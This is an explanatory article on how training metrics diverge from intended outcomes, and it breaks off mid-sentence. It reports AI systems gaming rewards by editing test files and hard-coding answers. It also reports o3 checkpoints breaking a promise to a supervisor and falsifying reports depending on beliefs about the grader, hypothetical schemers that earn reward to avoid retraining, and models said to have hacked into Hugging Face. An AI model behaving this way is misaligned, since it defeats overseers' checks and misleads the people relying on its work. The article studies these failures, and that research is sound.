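# How a training metric becomes an AI system's goal in practice, and why reward design is hard

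## Training metrics and the outcomes they stand for

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data and scores rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers choose a metric, a number they use to judge the system, and a training procedure adjusts the system to improve that number. The metric stands in for an intended outcome, which is what the developers want to happen in the world, and most of which nobody writes down. For example, a hospital wants its pneumonia patients found and treated, but the metric might be how well a program's ranking of X-rays agrees with a set of labels. The metric and the intended outcome often agree well enough for training to be useful, but where they disagree, training improves the metric, because the metric is what the procedure computes.

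### Losses, rewards and policies

A model is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. In *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models (models that predict and write text), Nathan Lambert says modern ones have billions to trillions of parameters. The training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It works out whether increasing or decreasing each parameter slightly would improve the score, makes that change, and repeats the process many times.

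The simplest score is a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a known right answer, so lower is better. In its first phase of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Lowering the total loss over a large body of text makes the model better at predicting text.

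A loss of this kind needs a correct answer to compare against, but many tasks, such as steering a boat or replying to a worried message, have no single correct answer. Somebody can still judge how well an attempt went, and reinforcement learning works from such judgements. The system acts, and a grader, which may be a formula, a program, a person or another model, gives the result a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the process repeats. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

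For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the response. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual method. The model writes a batch of responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the update shifts the parameters to make the tokens in the responses that scored well more likely. Two kinds of grader matter most for language models. One is a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. The other is a program that checks the result, for instance by running a test suite or comparing the answer with an answer key, and the reward it computes is called a verifiable reward.

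The general aim fits on one line. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to the same textbook, training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a discount factor no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The developers' wishes enter this expression only through the r's. A wish that changes no reward has no effect on which policy comes out on top.

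Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model that already writes well, and developers usually want to keep it from drifting too far. They therefore save the policy as it stood before this training and call it the reference policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective, which in words is

average reward − β × (distance from the reference policy).

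The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given distance.

The survey also distinguishes the true reward, which would express the intended outcome exactly but cannot be observed, from the proxy reward, which training uses. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true reward would. Lambert writes that a reward signal based on human preferences is "at best a proxy objective".

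### Three jobs for one number

Developers use metrics for three distinct purposes when making a model. The first is to update the model during training, as with a loss or a reward. The second is to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep, when to stop training and what to release. A metric used this way is called the selection measure. The third is to report success to a manager, a customer or the readers of a paper.

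A metric that drives training updates may have to be computed millions of times, so it must be quick and inexpensive to compute. A metric used only to measure success can be slow and expensive to produce, such as the verdict of a panel of doctors on a few hundred cases.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using three separate sets of images. They updated the networks to reduce the loss on the first set. They used the loss on the second set to decide when to adjust or stop training. After each full pass through the data without improvement, they cut the step size tenfold, and after three such passes they stopped. They reported results on the third set, which played no part in the training.

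Teams often use the same metric for training, choosing a checkpoint and reporting results. Suppose a team trains a coding model on the share of tests that its programs pass, keeps the checkpoint with the highest share, and publishes that share as the result. The team has no second metric to check the first against.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of a proxy diverging from its intended outcome. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the course quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, as most players would try to do. But it rewarded the agent for the game's score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

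OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after each hit. It steered in a large circle, timing each lap to knock the targets over just as they came back. Along the way it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way down the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

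The boat scored better than human players. Training and the benchmark used the same score, so the boat would have looked like a success in a table of benchmark scores, and people could discover the problem only by watching the boat play.

The boat went in circles because of a fault in the reward, not because it was a clumsy learner. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, used the same race to explain that rewarding the boat for the blocks along the track had changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles became the best way to play. A stronger learning algorithm would have found the lagoon sooner. Clark and Amodei added that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, and they had expected this one to work too.

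### The pneumonia classifier

The problem can arise without reinforcement learning, and even without an agent that takes actions. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained only estimated the probability of disease from an image, and the loss compared each estimate with a label.

The researchers trained their main model on pooled X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They judged it by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third source, a patient-care network in Indiana.

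Much of the gap arose because 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ranked images only by the hospital they came from scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The researchers also trained a separate network to identify an image's source, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both institutions. Some of the clues were metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the frame to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image even without them.

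A network can recognise hospitals, but this does not prove that the pneumonia model relied on that ability, so Zech and colleagues tested for it directly. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, all with the same overall rate of pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia rate in the training images | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
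|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the label, the metric rose by 0.16, while performance on patients from elsewhere, if anything, fell. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia; the 0.815 above has a 95 percent interval of 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled model had also learned something about disease, since it still scored 0.805 on patients from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on patients from the National Institutes of Health alone, where knowing the hospital is no help. The headline figure of 0.931 therefore reflects what the model learned about both disease and hospitals.

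Testing on three separate sets of images did not reveal the shortcut. Each set was used for a different purpose, but all three came from the same two institutions, so the shortcut lowered the loss on the training set and the second set and raised the reported AUC on the third. Testing on a fourth set from elsewhere exposed it.

### Wiener, Goodhart and Strathern

The worry is much older than either example. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote about machines that learn from a score in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The checkers programs of the day weighted features of the board, such as pieces gained or lost, and periodically revised the weights to match the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

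Wiener then imagined using the same technique to control a nuclear arsenal. Nobody could train the machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, he warned, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" even if the country did not survive. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

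Goodhart's law, which machine learning researchers now cite, came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target that was easier to control. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England for many years, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on the British experience. In an entry on *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls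 the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the idea with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

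The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had expressed the idea in similar words a year earlier. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and broader, because it leaves out the statistics and applies to exam results as well as the money supply.

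Wang and colleagues apply her wording to the training of language models, and it fits the boat race well enough. Goodhart's own explanation fits the pneumonia model less well. He says that a new target gives people a reason to change what they do, and the old relationship fails because they change. No patient or radiographer in Indiana changed anything in response to the model. The link between hospital and disease was real in the training data but did not hold elsewhere. Because the adage covers both kinds of failure, later researchers have split it into four separate effects.

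## How a score shapes a model, and when the model comes to pursue it

Reinforcement learning changes a policy by repeating one short calculation, often millions of times. This calculation explains how exploiting a loophole in the reward can stay rare for most of a training run, then become the dominant behavior within a small part of the run. Whether the finished model is in any sense trying to get the reward is a separate question. Researchers argued about it for years using thought experiments and simple games, and in 2026 a group at OpenAI and Apollo Research published a way to measure it in large language models.

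### One update, step by step

The simplest methods go by the name of policy gradient. Suppose a language model is working on a coding task. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer, choosing each token at random with the probabilities its policy gives.
2. The grader returns a reward, R.
3. The training procedure works out, for each parameter, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the probability of that same answer.
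4. The procedure shifts all the parameters to make the answer more likely, by an amount proportional to R. If R is negative, it makes the answer less likely.

In symbols,

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes from step 3, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If J is the average reward, and E means an average over everything the policy might do, then

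∇J(θ) = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)].

On average, then, each update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

The reward affects the update only as a multiplier. The update doesn't depend on the grader's reasons, so a correct program and a program that fooled the tests are reinforced equally if they get the same reward. In this simple version, every token of an answer gets the same multiplier, whether or not it helped. Most systems first subtract the average reward from R, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the rest less likely. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

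### A loophole tried once in a hundred attempts

Suppose the model has only two ways to handle the task. The intended one is to write a decent program, which earns 0.6 because a few tests fail. The loophole is to edit the tests, which earns 1.0. At the start the model tries the loophole 1 percent of the time.

A softmax policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each action, and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that number. In step 3, the slope for the action just taken is then 1 minus its probability. With a learning rate of 1, each intended attempt therefore raises the intended action's logit by 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006, and lowers the loophole's by the same amount. A loophole attempt raises the loophole's logit by 1.0 × 0.99, or 0.99.

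In a typical hundred attempts, the 99 intended ones push the model toward the intended behavior by a total of 0.594, and the single loophole attempt pushes it toward the loophole by 0.99. The net push is toward the loophole, even though the model hardly ever uses it, because an action that is already almost certain can't become much more likely.

If p is the loophole's probability, the average push on its logit is 0.4p(1 − p), with an equal and opposite push on the other logit. In continuous time this gives

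dp/dt = 0.8p²(1 − p)².

Solving the equation gives the time each stage takes:

| Loophole's share of attempts | Time units |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,131 |
| 1% to 10% | 119 |
| 10% to 50% | 17 |
| 50% to 90% | 17 |

In going from 1 percent to 50 percent, the model spends nearly nine tenths of the time reaching 10 percent. Over that stretch the average reward rises only from 0.604 to 0.64, and then it climbs to 0.8 in 17 time units. Developers who watched only the reward would see a nearly flat line followed by a sudden improvement, and might well mistake the improvement for a new skill. The speed of the change is proportional to the difference between the two rewards, so halving that difference would double every time in the table.

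Real training is messier, but it also depends on the starting point. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the highest-scoring action started with a probability of 5 percent and a lower-scoring one with 1 percent, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, the updates first pulled the policy towards the lower-scoring action, and it took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. The highest-scoring behaviour can be a useful skill or a harmful loophole, and the same slowness can delay either.

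If p is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero too, so an action the model never tries is never reinforced. A softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero, but training samples only a finite number of attempts, and an action with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably not appear in a million of them. Some faster variants of the method can make this worse. *Small steps no more* (2025) describes how their aggressive updates can commit a system to one action before it has tried the others, so it may repeat an inferior action forever.

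For language models, this means that some loopholes go unused throughout training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) think that many current models finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. A training run without reward hacking may therefore reflect which actions the model happened to sample, and a model that explores more could find the loophole under the same reward.

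### Three meanings of "goal"

The two-action policy consists of two numbers and contains no representation of a grader, a test or a reward. It still ends up exploiting the loophole almost every time, so it can look as if a high reward is its goal.

The word "goal" has at least three meanings here. The *selected goal* is what the training procedure favours, which is a high reward by whatever route. The *apparent goal* is what an observer would infer from the model's behaviour. The *internal goal*, if there is one, is something the model represents and uses to choose its actions.

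*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes these distinctions using the terms base objective, behavioural objective and mesa-objective. It defines the behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The term "mesa-objective" applies only when a learned system runs its own search for good actions, and it means the objective used in that search. Many trained systems may not run such a search, and those systems have only the selected and apparent goals.

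### The coin at the end of the level

The selected goal and the apparent goal can differ even when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers wanted the agent to collect the coin, so this reward had no loophole.

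In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The computer kept generating new levels, so the agent could not memorise a route. The agent learned to play well. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but scores badly, and it behaves as though it were pursuing some other reward. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the system's behaviour: that it was an agent pursuing some reward, or that it was a "device" following a rule without any goal. They classify a low-reward case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent explanation fits the behaviour better. In a small grid world, the test gave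 a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then placed the coins at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, since a character crossing the level often bumps into the coin anyway. The small advantage could have come from avoiding lava and monsters, and the trained agent did not turn back for coins it had passed.

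Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their agent, which had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so even this small system had no single internal goal.

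The same study includes cases where it was unclear which generalisation the reward implied. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though every reward it had received fitted both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line". In another maze, agents were rewarded for opening chests, which needed keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce learned to collect them, and kept doing so in mazes where half the keys were useless. The agents came across keys more often than they opened chests, which may have made keys easier to learn from.

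More varied training fixed the coin problem without any change to the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in testing. These researchers knew which two ideas they had to separate, but developers of a large model would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training it had picked up.

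The circling boat kept earning a high score because its reward was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin. A better reward function would have helped the boat but not the CoinRun agent.

### Turner's case that reward is not the target

In CoinRun, the agent pursued something that had accompanied reward during training. Alex Turner argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is what to expect in general. He disputed the common assumption that a sufficiently capable system trained on reward will come to pursue reward itself.

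Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably takes the reward and leaves the task undone rather than doing the task for no reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the AI is recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so training strengthens those computations. The AI may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so Turner sees no reason why the AI should press the button itself. An AI that wants the rubbish put away has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

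He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He therefore makes the more radical claim that developers should treat a reward as an instruction to change the model in a certain way, and not as a statement of how good an outcome is. In his view, a reward matters because of the behaviour it produces.

He considers the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that seek it. He replies that evolution selected for the number of descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for seeking reward.

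Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually learn the best policy for its reward. Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in practice, because they require the system to try everything. If such guarantees applied to people, he notes, a person's brain would force them to travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never taken.

One reply accepts the mechanism but disputes the assumption in Turner's red-object argument that reward always matches success at the task during training. In practice, the two often differ. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. When some of the tests are wrong, a model whose goal is correct code loses reward that a model whose goal is reward would get. Training favours reward-seeking in every such case, just as it favours the loophole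 in the two-action example each time the model uses it.

Mallen and Shlegeris add that a general motive has an advantage over a collection of narrow habits. In an unfamiliar task, the model may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what the grader would reward. Training then strengthens the general motive, and does so again in the next unfamiliar task. Turner had allowed for something similar, writing that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward from many directions.

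Reward-seeking is only one of the motives that would earn a model the highest possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris list two others. A model might have a patchwork of separate drives, one for each kind of reward its developers use. Or it might be a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and earns reward so that training will leave it in place. All three would look alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect habits from earlier training and a preference for simpler or quicker computations to also affect which one develops.

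Another reply is that a language model has already read a great deal about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner's rubbish-collecting AI learns about its button late. Thoughts about graders, tests and rewards can therefore occur early, and training can strengthen them if they help. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods of the kind described above.

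Part of the dispute is about wording. After Turner challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio over a talk on the subject, a commenter on the essay suggested that the two had meant different things. Training searches for a policy that earns high reward, but the resulting policy need not seek reward itself. In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that training a model with reward does not, by definition, make the model seek it. He still thought reward-seeking very likely in practice, and cited Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had cheated on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works).

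Turner seems right that selecting for reward does not guarantee a model that pursues it. His argument that reward-pursuing models are unlikely is weaker for language models, which are trained on flawed rewards across many tasks and have a concept of a grader. Järviniemi's example does not settle whether models pursue reward, because a model can cheat on a test without reward being its goal.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

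Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two ideas that people often run together. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because of a belief about what the grader rewards. Either can occur without the other, which gives four cases:

| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | A model sees that it can hard-code the answers to the tests, concludes that this would score higher, and does it. | The boat circles for points with no concept of a reward. |
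| **No reward hacking** | A model sees that it can hard-code the answers, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task properly. | A model solves the task as intended and never considers the score. |

Developers watching the outputs would see the same honest program from both models in the bottom row. But the model that avoids cheating because a grader might catch it could cheat once it believed that nobody was checking or that the grader was easy to fool.

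Meinke thinks that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. He is inferring motive from behaviour, and other motives could lead to the same act. The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly says that older systems found loopholes by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated. Such a model may find a loophole that random trial would almost never reach, so the long slow start in the two-action example offers less protection.

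### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives, because the model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning that belief. Prompting the model to choose between the grader and the user does not reveal its motives well either. In one such test, a model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

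*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, measure it by changing those beliefs and observing whether the model's behaviour changes too. The definition includes models that act on such beliefs without explicitly reasoning about reward.

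They instil the beliefs by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a world where some claim is true. One claim might be that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary for-loops. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI acting on it, because the model could simply copy the behaviour.

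Teaching a single belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns of the grader's preference may assume that users share it, and write comprehensions to please the users. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, with the opposite preference. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and the users want loops, and another copy on the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the work, defines the result as

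grader gap = rate of f when (grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate of f when (grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where f is the feature in question, here the use of comprehensions. If the copies use comprehensions 90 and 20 percent of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the users would have a negative gap.

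When averaging over several features, the researchers convert each rate x to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), before subtracting. A feature that a model already uses 98 percent of the time can rise by at most two percentage points, so with plain rates the small change could be mistaken for indifference.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

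A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly than the Kimi model. The invented documents never mention altering test files, so the larger gaps suggest that training on one trick made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

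### Beliefs about the grader during the o3 training run

The researchers then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The parties included a fictional European Union law on coding style, which served as a control because a model had little reason to act on it.

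Averaged over all the tasks, the grader's advantage over each of users, leadership and the invented law grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become more obedient to any authority in the documents. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so remembered them more often, but found that neither adequately explained the trend. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

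Quotation marks and for-loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In their test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use one file-editing tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

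| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before it saw any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the model keeping its word when it believed the grader rewards honesty. Because this honesty depended on what the model thought would score well, a developer who saw only the 9 percent might wrongly conclude that the model had become honest. A second test, in which the model is pressured to falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

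The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and from checkpoints without the safety training that released models receive. Most of the tasks were short, and the models did not always recall the planted beliefs in more complicated ones. The method worked reliably only after many adjustments to the documents and the training, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. A more capable model might notice that the beliefs were planted and hide its usual preferences.

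The results also don't rule out part of Turner's argument. The grader gap shows that a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, but it doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid retraining. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a model that would choose reward without completing the task. The promise test didn't offer that choice, because a model that broke its promise also finished the task.

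Evidence about a model's goals has to come partly from its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's reports on its own systems. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using the representation to earn reward, but this does not establish that reward was its ultimate goal.

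## Why a written measure and the intended outcome come apart

Reward-seeking matters mostly because the reward rarely matches what developers want in every case. Developers have to turn what they want into something a grader can compute, and doing so loses or distorts part of it. Researchers have catalogued the ways this happens and tried to work out mathematically when an imperfect proxy is still safe to optimise. The answer depends heavily on how far training can move the policy from familiar behaviour.

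### Five sources of the gap

The simplest mistake is to leave out something that people value. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to set the strictness of a lockdown in a simulated epidemic, based on test results. The proxy reward counted infections but omitted the political damage from the policy's decisions, so training did not discourage politically damaging ones.

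A measure can also reward the right things in the wrong proportions. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

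Even a small misplaced reward can make an agent stop pursuing the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a valuable goal through a stepping stone. If the goal gives a reward of 100, but each visit is followed by about a thousand unrewarded steps before the agent can try again, the average reward is about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent on the stepping stone, a twentieth of the goal's value, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever.

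Sometimes the measure covers too little of the situation. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using people's judgments of which of two video clips looked closer to success. The people saw the scene from only one camera angle, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

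In other cases the measure captures the wrong concept. A programmer who wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. This got the agent out of its first room, but it then stopped in the starting town. Moving water, flowers and passers-by there kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn rewards without reaching new places.

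The last source of the gap is the environment, which can allow a behavior nobody thought to rule out. Simulated walking robots usually have to start again once their torso drops below a certain height. One team removed that rule while searching for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, from constant to none. The team had assumed that a robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the robot fell over at once and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

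### Flawed rewards and under-constrained environments

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well by doing something the designers did not want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent uses a bug or an omission to avoid the challenge.

Experiments with the video game StarCraft II had faults both in the reward and in the boundary of the training area. Researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemies off. In other experiments, the reward tracked the right thing, but the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then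 took over and fought the battle competently, so rewards rose and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight.

The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues call the line between the groups "fuzzy" because the same behaviour would count as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on a field with no edge, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers built walls around the field and added a penalty for going outside it.

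A physical environment is harder to isolate than a simulated one. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had to build a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second. It instead built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, so the signal looked steady. A longer sample might have revealed the problem, and a shielded room might have blocked the signals.

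The distinction is mainly useful for choosing a fix. It also means that nobody can judge a reward without looking at the environment it is used in. If the targets in CoastRunners had been laid out differently, training on the same score might have produced a boat that raced.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Since every practical proxy has some flaw, developers need to know which flaws are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They assume that some true reward does express what the developers want, which is itself open to dispute. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

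J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward, or return. In other words, the proxy favours one policy and the true reward favours the other. If no such pair exists, the two are *unhackable*, and no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true result worse. The definition is relative to an environment and to a set of policies.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, so it has eight policies. The owner values the rooms equally, which gives a true reward of [1, 1, 1], one point per room. Two proxies leave something out:

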